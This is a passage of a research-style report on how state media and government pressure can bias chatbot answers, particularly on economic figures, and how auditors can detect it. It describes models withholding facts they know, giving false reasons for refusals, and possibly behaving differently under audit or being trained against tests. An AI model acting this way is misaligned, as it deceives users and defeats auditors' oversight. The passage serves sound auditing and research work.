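A model could memorize state media without its answers becoming more favorable to the state. To test this, the third study used Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta whose training data included very little Chinese. The researchers further pretrained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, and a third on Chinese web pages that did not match any state text. The unscripted articles were matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length.

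All three copies then had the same post-training in English and answered 144 political questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a model without the additional pretraining. After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, it judged the new answer more favourable almost 80% of the time, compared with about 50% if the added text had made no difference.

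The other two copies also became more favourable, so part of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. But scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news on similar subjects, which suggests that the government's own wording matters. After 64,000 examples, the models answered one question like this:

| Additional training text | Is China an autocracy? |
| --- | --- |
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
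| General web pages | Yes, the Communist Party leads the government |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it has a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy |

The experiment may exaggerate the effect on commercial models. The researchers trained Llama 2 on the scripted news after the rest of its pretraining data, and text that comes late in training probably influences a model more. New Chinese text may also have less effect on a model already trained on a lot of Chinese. The effect was weaker when the researchers did the post-training in Chinese, but it appeared again in a newer model, Llama 3.1.

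### Asking the same question in different languages

The additional training changed answers in Chinese much more than answers in English. If commercial models have learned from the same kind of text, they should be more favourable to the Chinese government when answering in Chinese. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers to the same question asked in Chinese and in English. They read both answers in one language, so they could not tell which answer came from which language. They chose the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable 75% of the time for questions about China and 53% of the time, close to chance, for other questions.

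With AI models as judges, the figure for China ranged from 69% for Claude Sonnet to 88% for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same tendency with 952 questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

State media is only one possible cause of the differences between Chinese and English answers. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, regardless of what state media publishes. English text could also be unfairly hostile to China, in which case the Chinese answers might be more accurate. The same doubts apply to the language differences that Huang and colleagues found in DeepSeek and o3-mini-high.

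The sixth study reduces this problem by comparing 37 countries. In each, one language dominates and at least 70% of its speakers live there, so the country's own media should supply much of the text in that language. Four models answered about 134 questions per country in English and in the local language. The less free a country's press was, the more the local-language answers favoured its government. For countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or the local ones were slightly more critical. Press freedom should make no difference if the cause were simply that people everywhere write more kindly about their own country.

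The researchers also asked about the United States and China in the same languages and mostly did not find this pattern. Countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, such as wealth and the amount of text online, so the comparison cannot isolate state media as the cause.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results together. Their argument is convincing for political answers, mainly because the Llama experiment shows that the mechanism can work and the 37-country comparison shows that the pattern is not limited to China. The size of the effect in a commercial model is still unknown. The researchers believe the influence has been unintentional so far, since governments wrote this material for human readers.

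### Newer models

Most of the original tests used models from 2023 and 2024, so the researchers repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies with models from 2026. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the paper's companion website, lists ten of these newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They completed more of the state phrases than the older models had, but some of this increase may come from changes in the test. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment, let them write four times as much, and counted a matching phrase anywhere in the answer. They also applied the new matching rule to the old answers, but those answers were shorter.

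*Model Audit* compared nine models' answers to 828 questions in Chinese and English, using six AI models as judges. After two years of progress in AI, every model was still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. In the comparison across countries, which now covered 38, the correlation between press freedom and favourable local-language answers was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

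### How much of this concerns the economy

The six studies include little about economics. In the first, "economy" was among the keywords with high match rates, so at least 3.28% of the documents it picked out contained official wording. But the search required "economy" to appear with "society" or "development", and "economic and social development" is itself a stock official phrase. An ordinary article about copper prices might not have matched the search.

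The political questions covered 12 kinds of institution, including the central bank. Seven of the 144 questions about China were about whether its central bank was corrupt, democratic or trustworthy, not whether the bank's statistics or forecasts were right. Turkey was among the 37 countries, but the researchers did not ask about its inflation rate. Users asked ChatGPT how China's economy was doing and whether there would be a financial crisis in 2024, but the fifth study left such questions out unless they mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

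One of the memorized passages was a May 2015 report on a cut in Chinese interest rates. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus all completed it and gave the new rates correctly as 5.1% for loans and 2.25% for deposits. State-coordinated news can be accurate, and learning this report would give a model more information about the Chinese economy.

A smaller test in the paper's supplement is closer to the problem of official figures. The researchers asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, at what age children should receive particular vaccines. The models most often gave the age on the American schedule. Where a country's recommendation differed from the American one, they still gave the American age 51% to 69% of the time. They were more likely to give the local age if few people outside the country spoke its language.

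A model may repeat whichever official number is most common in its training data, even if that number comes from another government. It would probably also repeat an official inflation rate that appears in thousands of articles rather than a little-known rival estimate, though nobody has tested this.

### When bad news is missing

Governments also remove text, but none of the six studies tested the effect of removal separately. The best evidence on missing bad news comes from finance. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek (versions 4.1 and R1, according to slides by Wang, Cao and Yi, 2026) to forecast the share prices and earnings of Chinese companies.

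ChatGPT was more optimistic than DeepSeek, even though a Chinese model might be expected to talk up the Chinese economy. Boing Boing's *Harvard*, which cites figures from Harvard Business Review, reports that ChatGPT's price forecasts for about 5,000 companies were 12.5% higher than DeepSeek's and that its errors were 13% larger.

The likely reason is that Chinese media had published bad news about these companies, but little of it had reached ChatGPT. The gap between the models varied with differences in news coverage between the two countries and was smaller for companies that also listed their shares abroad. It disappeared when the researchers supplied Chinese news along with the question. This last test is the most persuasive because it changed the information without changing the models.

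Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to the information available to each model, and do not suggest that a government asked for optimistic answers from ChatGPT. But the result shows that a model can become too optimistic just because bad news is missing from its training data. If a censor removed the bad news from the Chinese web as well, DeepSeek would probably become too optimistic too, and no Chinese articles would be left to correct either model.

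Chinese text made models' answers more favorable to the government in one set of experiments and more critical of companies in another. Both results make sense if Chinese media can report a company's falling profits more freely than they can criticize the Communist Party. Their freedom to discuss national growth or unemployment falls between the two, since China controls commentary on the general trend more tightly than on individual cases. Answers based on Chinese sources are therefore not always more positive.

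### Economic answers that lean without state pressure

Some leanings in economic answers have no obvious connection to state media. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to predict published findings about cause and effect, such as how a higher minimum wage affects hiring. From 10,490 findings in leading economics and finance journals, they picked out 1,056 on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results.

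Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the published result favoured intervention. Closed models averaged 72.5% accuracy on those results and 64.1% on results that favoured markets. Across all the models, the gap was largest for health care, at 20 percentage points, while for trade it was 1 point. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 leaned slightly towards markets.

Matching the two groups of findings for difficulty reduced the average gap only from 10.5 to 9.5 points, so little of it seems to come from market-favouring findings being harder to predict. Some of the lean may be a reasonable guess based on the research literature. Of the findings that agreed with one side or the other, 58% favoured intervention, and the models predicted that direction about 60% of the time. A model that predicted intervention 58% of the time, whatever the finding, would correctly predict about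 58% of the results that favoured intervention and 42% of the rest.

The lean appears in both American and Chinese models. It would match the official narrative of a government that was expanding welfare and contradict that of a government that was cutting it. Someone who tested a chatbot only in a country that was expanding welfare could easily mistake the lean for obedience to the government.

### Inherited and ordered bias

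*Inherited bias* comes from one-sided text in the training data, so it can make answers match an official narrative without any contact between the government and the provider. *Ordered bias* comes from changes someone made to the model, its instructions or its filters to satisfy a government. As used here, the term covers changes made after a legal order or a phone call, and changes a company makes because it guesses what officials want.

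If a foreign chatbot tells a Velnian only that inflation is 9%, the user may not be able to tell whether the model never learned the university's figure of 24% or an engineer removed it. Either way, the user doesn't see who published the 9% figure, which would have served as a warning in a newspaper. Argentines could discount official inflation figures because they knew who had published them. Brandon Stewart, a researcher on the state media paper, told Princeton SPIA that language models "separate the message from the messenger".

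Bias inherited from training data should appear in models from many companies, including those with no interests to protect in the country, and should be strongest in the local language. GPT and Claude models' answers about Chinese politics fit this pattern, but DeepSeek's fit it less well. DeepSeek's R1 model was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions that Waight and colleagues asked, and the newer V4 Pro strongly favours China even in English. Chinese regulation could explain the difference, but so could a larger share of Chinese text in DeepSeek's training data. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) also distinguish bias in the data from guardrails that developers add, and note that a model's displayed reasoning can reveal explicit directives.

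Some bias comes from state orders that act through the training data. China limits which sources developers may use, so a model trained under those limits has the same gaps as its data.

A provider can try to repair inherited bias without anyone's permission by removing duplicate articles, adding independent sources, or making the chatbot look for rival estimates before it answers. Supplying the missing news worked for the company forecasts. But blocking state websites would leave most of the copied wording in place, and a search cannot find an estimate that nobody dared to publish. Translating every question into English before the model answers it would hide the difference between languages, but the answers would still depend on one-sided text.

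If a ministry orders a company to leave out the 24% inflation estimate, more training data would not help, because the company already has it. To resist, the company has to refuse, go to court, tell its users or leave the market, and it could lose money or its licence by doing any of these. Refusing government requests does not remove bias learned from training data. A company that rejected every request could still tell Velnians only that inflation is 9%, because its model's training data contained almost no other figure.

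## How to detect pressure on economic answers

A chatbot that gives only the official inflation figure may never have learned of a rival estimate, or someone may have stopped it from giving one. To tell these two causes apart, an auditor needs to know how the chatbot answers about other countries, how it answered last month, and whether the same model answers differently outside the company's own service.

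The closest precedent for such an audit is AI Watchman, which tracks refusals on social issues. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) used it to ask models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages every two weeks. An economic audit could borrow the fixed questions and regular schedule, but it would also have to judge the content of the answers.

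### Choosing the questions

The auditor starts with official economic figures that can be compared with independent measurements, such as those based on online prices. The sample should include both disputed and undisputed figures. In Argentina, official inflation between 2007 and 2011 was less than half the rate calculated from online prices, while in Chile the two rates nearly matched. A good chatbot mentions the dispute about Argentina and doesn't invent one about Chile. Turkey is a useful harder case because the best-known alternative to its official figure is itself doubtful, and a good answer would explain why.

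Asking about Argentina also helps distinguish carelessness from pressure. The government that falsified the figures left office in 2015, so a chatbot that still presents them as fact is probably badly informed rather than under pressure. If it also presents China's official growth rate as fact, carelessness could explain that too.

For each quantity, the auditor asks about four things:

- the level ("How fast did prices rise in Velnia last year?")
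- the trend ("Is inflation in Velnia falling?")
- reliability ("Can I trust Velnia's inflation figures?")
- the outlook ("What will happen to prices in Velnia next year?")

The reliability question prompts the chatbot to mention a dispute, while the level question tests whether it does so unprompted. A chatbot could mention the dispute only when asked about reliability, which matters because many users will ask only for the number. The outlook question has no correct answer yet, so the auditor compares the reply with the range of published forecasts.

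The auditor asks each question in English and in the country's main language, and a native speaker checks that the two versions mean the same thing. The questions should also cover different years, because Argentina's official inflation figure, for example, needs a warning for 2010 but not for 2005.

Comparing answers about different countries is difficult because their economies differ, and a gloomier answer about one of them may be accurate. One solution is for the auditor to write a short passage about a hypothetical year in which official growth was 5% and a private estimate was 2.8%. The auditor then asks the model for a summary, changing only the name of the country between tests. Both figures are in the passage, so ignorance can't explain a summary that leaves one out.

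AI Watchman asks models to repeat a text, which has the same advantage. In February 2025 DeepSeek refused to repeat a Wikipedia text about Taiwan. In April it replaced the text with its own, which called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China".

### Scoring the answers

Before the first test, the auditor writes down what a good answer to each question would contain. For example, an answer about China's growth in 2024 would contain the official 5% figure with its source, Rhodium's 2.8% figure, and a note that economists dispute the true rate.

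Each answer then gets four separate scores. In the Velnian example, where official inflation has risen from 4% to 9%, they might look like this:

| Answer | Accuracy | Sources named | Mentions the dispute | Tone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "9%" | Matches the official figure | None | No | Neutral |
| "9%, and price growth is easing thanks to firm government action" | Matches the official figure, but the trend is wrong | None | No | Favourable |
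| "The statistical office reports 9%, and a university index of online prices shows 24%" | Both figures correct | Both | Yes | Neutral |
| "24%" | Correct for online prices only | None | No | Neutral |

A single total score would not show what went wrong. The first answer shows deference, and the second shows reframing. Pressure from a government that wants optimism might change only an answer's tone.

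Auditors need to count refusals separately, but a new model may word its refusals differently. Dai and colleagues identified refusals by phrases such as "I can't repeat", and had to write an almost entirely new list when OpenAI replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5. An auditor who kept the old list would have recorded a fall in refusals that was partly due to the change in wording. GPT-5 also offered summaries or omitted passages. Dai and colleagues excluded these responses from their refusal rates and studied them separately.

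An AI judge can score thousands of answers, but people who speak the language should also score a random sample, without knowing which model or month each answer came from. Their scores are needed mainly to check whether the judge makes more mistakes in one group of answers than in another. Suppose a chatbot mentions the dispute in 70% of its answers in both English and Velnian, but the judge misses 10% of these mentions in English and 40% in Velnian. The measured rates would be 63% and 42%, a gap of 21 percentage points caused entirely by the judge's errors.

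### How many answers

If each answer is independent of the others, the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates the auditor wants to tell apart. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the rates are really equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real.

Suppose a chatbot leaves out a credible rival estimate in 10% of its answers about other countries and 20% of its answers about Velnia. The first term is 2.8², or 7.84. The term in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.16, or 0.25, and the squared difference is 0.01. The auditor therefore needs 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 196 answers per group. Telling 10% from 15% would take about 680 per group, and telling 10% from 40% would take about 29.

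Repeated answers to one question are not independent. An auditor who asks a single question 196 times gets a precise result for that question but learns little about how the chatbot treats Velnia in general. The usual correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per question and ρ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much more alike answers to the same question are than answers to different questions. With 20 questions, 10 answers to each and a ρ of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 200 answers give about as much information as 36 independent ones. Adding questions would improve the estimate more than repeating the existing ones.

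Some repetition is still necessary because a single answer can mislead. Dai and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.1 had begun to refuse some pages about abortion. They then asked it 100 times to repeat a related page on anti-abortion movements. It refused 75 times, although their regular runs had not recorded a refusal for that page. It never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers.

Paired questions need a different calculation, known as McNemar's test. Suppose an auditor asks 200 questions about Velnia and the same 200 about a comparison country. The chatbot mentions a dispute for both countries in 120 pairs, for neither in 50, only for the comparison country in 25, and only for Velnia in 5. The test uses only the 30 pairs in which the answers differ. If the chatbot treated the countries alike, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would happen in about 1 in 3,000 audits. Ignoring the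 pairing would raise that figure to about 1 in 30, making the evidence look much weaker than it is.

Such an audit should be affordable. Dai and colleagues estimated that running AI Watchman every week for a year would cost between $11,180 and $14,300, and that repeating the queries to measure variation could raise this a hundredfold. But their system makes models reproduce long articles. An economic audit with 200 questions in two languages and five answers to each would produce 2,000 short answers per round, probably about a twentieth as much text. Paying economists and native speakers to write the answer key and check the scores would cost more than running the queries.

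### Dating a change

An auditor who repeats the same questions every two weeks can compare a sudden change in the answers with events. Suppose the Velnian government dismisses the head of its statistical office on 1 March. In February, the auditor had asked 200 questions about disputed Velnian figures and 200 about disputed figures elsewhere. The auditor asks them all again in late March.

| Share of answers that mention a rival estimate | February | Late March | Change |
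| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Velnia | 70% | 40% | −30 points |
| Other countries | 72% | 66% | −6 points |

Rival estimates became rarer everywhere, perhaps because an update made the chatbot's answers shorter. Subtracting the general fall of 6 points leaves a fall of 24 points specific to Velnia. If the answers are independent, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the true figure is probably between 11 and 37 points.

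This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without pressure, answers about Velnia would have changed as much as answers about the other countries. The auditor can check this against earlier rounds. If the gap between Velnia and the rest also jumped by 20 points in October, when nothing had happened, the jump in March is much weaker evidence of pressure. The auditor can also test chatbots from other companies, since a call to one provider should not change the answers of a competitor that has no business in Velnia.

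Before looking at the answers, the auditor should also list the events to test. In a country with one newsworthy economic event a month, any change in the answers will fall within about two weeks of one.

In Dai and colleagues' clearest case, the share of pages about Israel's global image that GPT-4.1 refused to repeat rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September 2025. The researchers used the same versions of the pages throughout, so edits to the pages did not cause the increase. GPT-5 showed no such rise, which suggests the cause was specific to GPT-4.1. The change came during tense ceasefire negotiations over Gaza, but each topic had at most ten pages, so it involved about four pages. The researchers did not have enough evidence to connect it to outside pressure.

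Model updates are the most common innocent explanation for a change in answers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a new model on 9 July 2026 and revised behaviour rules on 18 August. The revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which could affect every answer to a question like "Why is the government lying about inflation?" But companies don't announce every change, so where a provider offers a dated version of its model, the auditor can test it alongside the current one. If the answers of both change on the same day, an update to the current model is unlikely to be the cause.

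Answers can also change because of new data, as they should, so the auditor has to update the answer key before every round and keep the old versions.

For chatbots that search the web, the auditor should save the pages each answer cites. If the university's site was offline in March, the chatbot may have had nothing to quote. If the government blocked the site, that would still be state influence, but not pressure on the AI provider.

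### Finding where the change was made

Several comparisons can narrow down the step at which a rival estimate disappears:

| Comparison | Where the estimate is missing | Likely place of the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's app and the same open-weight model on the auditor's computer | Only in the app | System prompt, web search, output filter, or an altered copy of the model |
| The post-trained model and its base model, which has had only pretraining | Only in the post-trained model | Post-training |
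| The chatbot with and without web search | Only with search | The pages that the search finds, or how the model uses them |
| The app and the developer interface, using the system prompt that the company has published | Only in the app | Unpublished instructions, web search or an output filter |
| All of these | Everywhere | Probably the pretraining data |

The first two comparisons require open-weight models, and the second also requires the developer to have released the base model. A base model continues text rather than answering questions, so its output is only roughly comparable with a chatbot's. Closed models allow only the web search and system prompt comparisons. When testing without web search, the auditor should ask about figures from before the model's training ended, because its training data doesn't include later ones.

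Anthropic publishes system prompts for its chatbot Claude, and its *Transparency Hub* directs readers to them. A published prompt that doesn't mention economic statistics is reassuring only if the chatbot is using that prompt. Asking the chatbot for its instructions is unreliable because it may withhold them or make them up. An authentic leaked copy of the prompt would be better evidence.

A filter may also remove an answer for a reason unrelated to its politics. Dai and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation filter separately from its models. The filter flagged 5.2% of pages on sensitive Chinese topics, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%. However, 81.5% of the filter's flags across all topics were for violence. A filter could remove an answer about bread riots for the same reason.

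Compressing a model to save computing power can change what it censors. The American company Perplexity modified a DeepSeek model to remove its political censorship. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports that a compressed copy still refused to discuss ten groups of topics sensitive to the Chinese government, while the uncompressed model refused none of them. Perplexity had tested the uncompressed model but was running the compressed one in its service for developers. It fixed the problem by April 2025. Someone who saw only the service's refusals might easily have blamed pressure from Beijing.

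### Avoided topics and withheld facts

An audit with a fixed list of questions can miss topics that the auditor did not think of. Rager and colleagues built a program that searches for topics a model refuses to discuss. They tested it on Tulu 3, an open model whose published training data covered 36 kinds of requests the model should refuse. The program found more than four-fifths of them.

It also found many political topics that a DeepSeek model refused, including Taiwan, human rights and censorship. No group of China-sensitive topics in the results concerns the economy. This is weak evidence that the model did not refuse economic subjects outright, but the search detects only refusals and would miss an answer that left out a rival estimate. The method also can't show whether developers trained a model to refuse a topic or the model generalized from refusing similar ones.

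Another line of research tests whether facts missing from a model's answers are suppressed or absent from the model. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tested this with 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. Ten ordinary answers to each question from a small Qwen model contained 26% of the relevant facts. After further training to encourage honesty in general, the figure was 73%. That training included nothing about these subjects, so the extra facts must already have been in the model.

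When Casademunt and colleagues showed the censored Qwen models their own answers but presented them as another model's work, the models also identified the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did. But no technique removed all the false answers, so an auditor who fails to find a fact in a model cannot conclude that the model lacks it.

These results show that models can hold back political facts, but they don't measure how often this happens. The researchers chose questions that a Qwen model tended to answer falsely, and none of their topics was economic. They also relied on an uncensored model to supply the correct facts. This would work less well for China's growth rate, because even a supposedly uncensored model might give the official 5% as settled. For economics, the auditor can start more simply, by asking the chatbot what Rhodium's estimate is. If the chatbot describes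 the estimate accurately but never mentions it when asked about growth, ignorance doesn't explain the omission.

### False alarms and evasion

A large audit will produce false alarms even if nobody has applied pressure. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one.

If pressure is rare, most alarms may be false. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 combinations of chatbot and country, and governments have secretly changed the answers in 20 of them. A test that detects 80% of real cases will find 16. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it will also flag 49 of the other 980, so about a quarter of the 65 alarms will be real. The auditor should repeat the test with new questions before publishing, and ask the company for an explanation.

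Rager and colleagues recorded both Chinese and American models refusing to give financial advice, so a model's refusal to say whether to move savings out of Velnia's currency may have nothing to do with Velnia's government. The reason a model gives for refusing isn't enough to establish the cause. In Dai and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as the reason for about 70% of its refusals, yet in more than 380 cases it repeated a page longer than one it had refused as too long.

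An audit can also miss a real change if the system behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. A provider could train its model to answer published audit questions well, or a model could answer more carefully when a question resembles a test. Rager and colleagues acknowledge that publishing audit methods lets developers train against them, but consider public awareness worth the risk.

Auditors can check whether a provider has prepared its chatbot for the test by publishing some questions and keeping others secret. If the chatbot mentions rival estimates in 80% of its answers to the published questions and 45% of its answers to equally difficult secret ones, the provider has probably prepared for the test. Auditors should write the secret questions like those of ordinary users, with spelling mistakes and irrelevant details, and mix them with questions about other subjects. They should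 also have some sent from ordinary accounts inside Velnia, since a provider could restrict answers only there, though this may be dangerous for the people who send them.

### What would prove a request

Suppose an audit finds that a chatbot stopped quoting the university's index on 4 March, only in the company's own app and only for Velnia. A ministry may have phoned the company, the company's lawyers may have misread a new law, an engineer may have guessed what the government wanted, or the university may have complained that the chatbot was misquoting its index. The answers would look the same in each case, so even a perfect audit cannot prove that anyone gave an order without evidence of what people said to each other.

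The best evidence would be a letter, email or note of a call asking for an answer to be changed, together with an internal record of an employee changing it. Some requests may already be in public archives. Google states on its form for governments, *Government authorities requesting content removal*, that it shares officials' explanations with Lumen, a public archive of removal requests, except in defamation cases. In May 2024 the form's list of products included Bard, the earlier name of the Gemini chatbot. But Google asks on the form for the address of the page where the content appears, which a chatbot's answer usually lacks, and a minister who wanted secrecy would not use the form.

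Lawsuits can force officials and companies to hand over documents, and can lead a judge to make a finding about the government's motives. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the judge who blocked the federal ban on Anthropic's products in March 2026 called the ban "First Amendment retaliation", although an appeals court sided with the military in April. That dispute was not about the models' answers. It reached court because Anthropic resisted, and a company that quietly agrees to drop an inflation estimate has no reason to sue.

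An employee could then be the only source. Whistleblower laws generally protect people who report lawbreaking or a serious danger to the public, and a request to drop an economic estimate may not involve either. In the United States, an employee would also have to judge whether a polite call amounted to an unlawful threat. The employee may have signed a confidentiality agreement too. A law that specifically protected employees who report government requests to change a model's answers would remove much of this uncertainty.

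### What companies disclose

AI companies already report some government requests, mostly for information about users. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 794 for the first half of 2026. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* counts 29 for the second half of 2025. Both companies have a category called "content requests", which means demands for users' conversations with the chatbot. Neither report has a category for requests to change what a model says.

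European law requires OpenAI to report orders from EU countries to act against illegal content. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, which covers ChatGPT, states that the company received no such orders that year. This is useful evidence, but the law counts only legally binding orders. The figure therefore excludes informal pressure, such as phone calls from a finance minister, and any orders from governments outside the EU.

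Google's *Government requests to remove content* is a better model. It counts both court orders and requests to check whether content breaks Google's own rules, which officials can make without legal power to order a removal. Maynard's *Government Requests to Remove Content from Google* describes the data since 2019, which cover 42 products and 22 reasons for requests, including criticism of the government. An AI company could publish the same information about its chatbot. An entry might read: "In March, the Velnian finance ministry phoned to ask us to stop quoting a private inflation index. We declined."

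In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), which covers local versions of its products, OpenAI also promises that ChatGPT will indicate in each response when it has left out information for legal reasons, what type of information it left out, and why. OpenAI says that adapting ChatGPT to a country may change its language or tone but not the "substance or balance of facts". In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI repeats a commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT.

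An auditor can test these promises. If Velnia banned private inflation estimates and ChatGPT then dropped the 24% estimate without a notice, OpenAI would have broken its promise. A notice that the law had removed the estimate would also help users, who would know to look for it elsewhere.

However, the promise of a notice covers only legal requirements, not phone calls. If OpenAI dropped the estimate after a call, it would probably break its rule on objectivity, but users would get no notice. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow its published rules, so a missing estimate could be an ordinary training failure. Other companies that build products on its models do not have to make the same promises.

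Governments may forbid companies from disclosing some requests. Anthropic's report gives the number of American national security demands as a range, after a one-year delay. For 2024 the range was 0 to 99, which does not reveal whether there were any. For requests to change a chatbot's answers, a range of 1 to 99 would be far more informative, because the public first needs to know whether there were any such requests.
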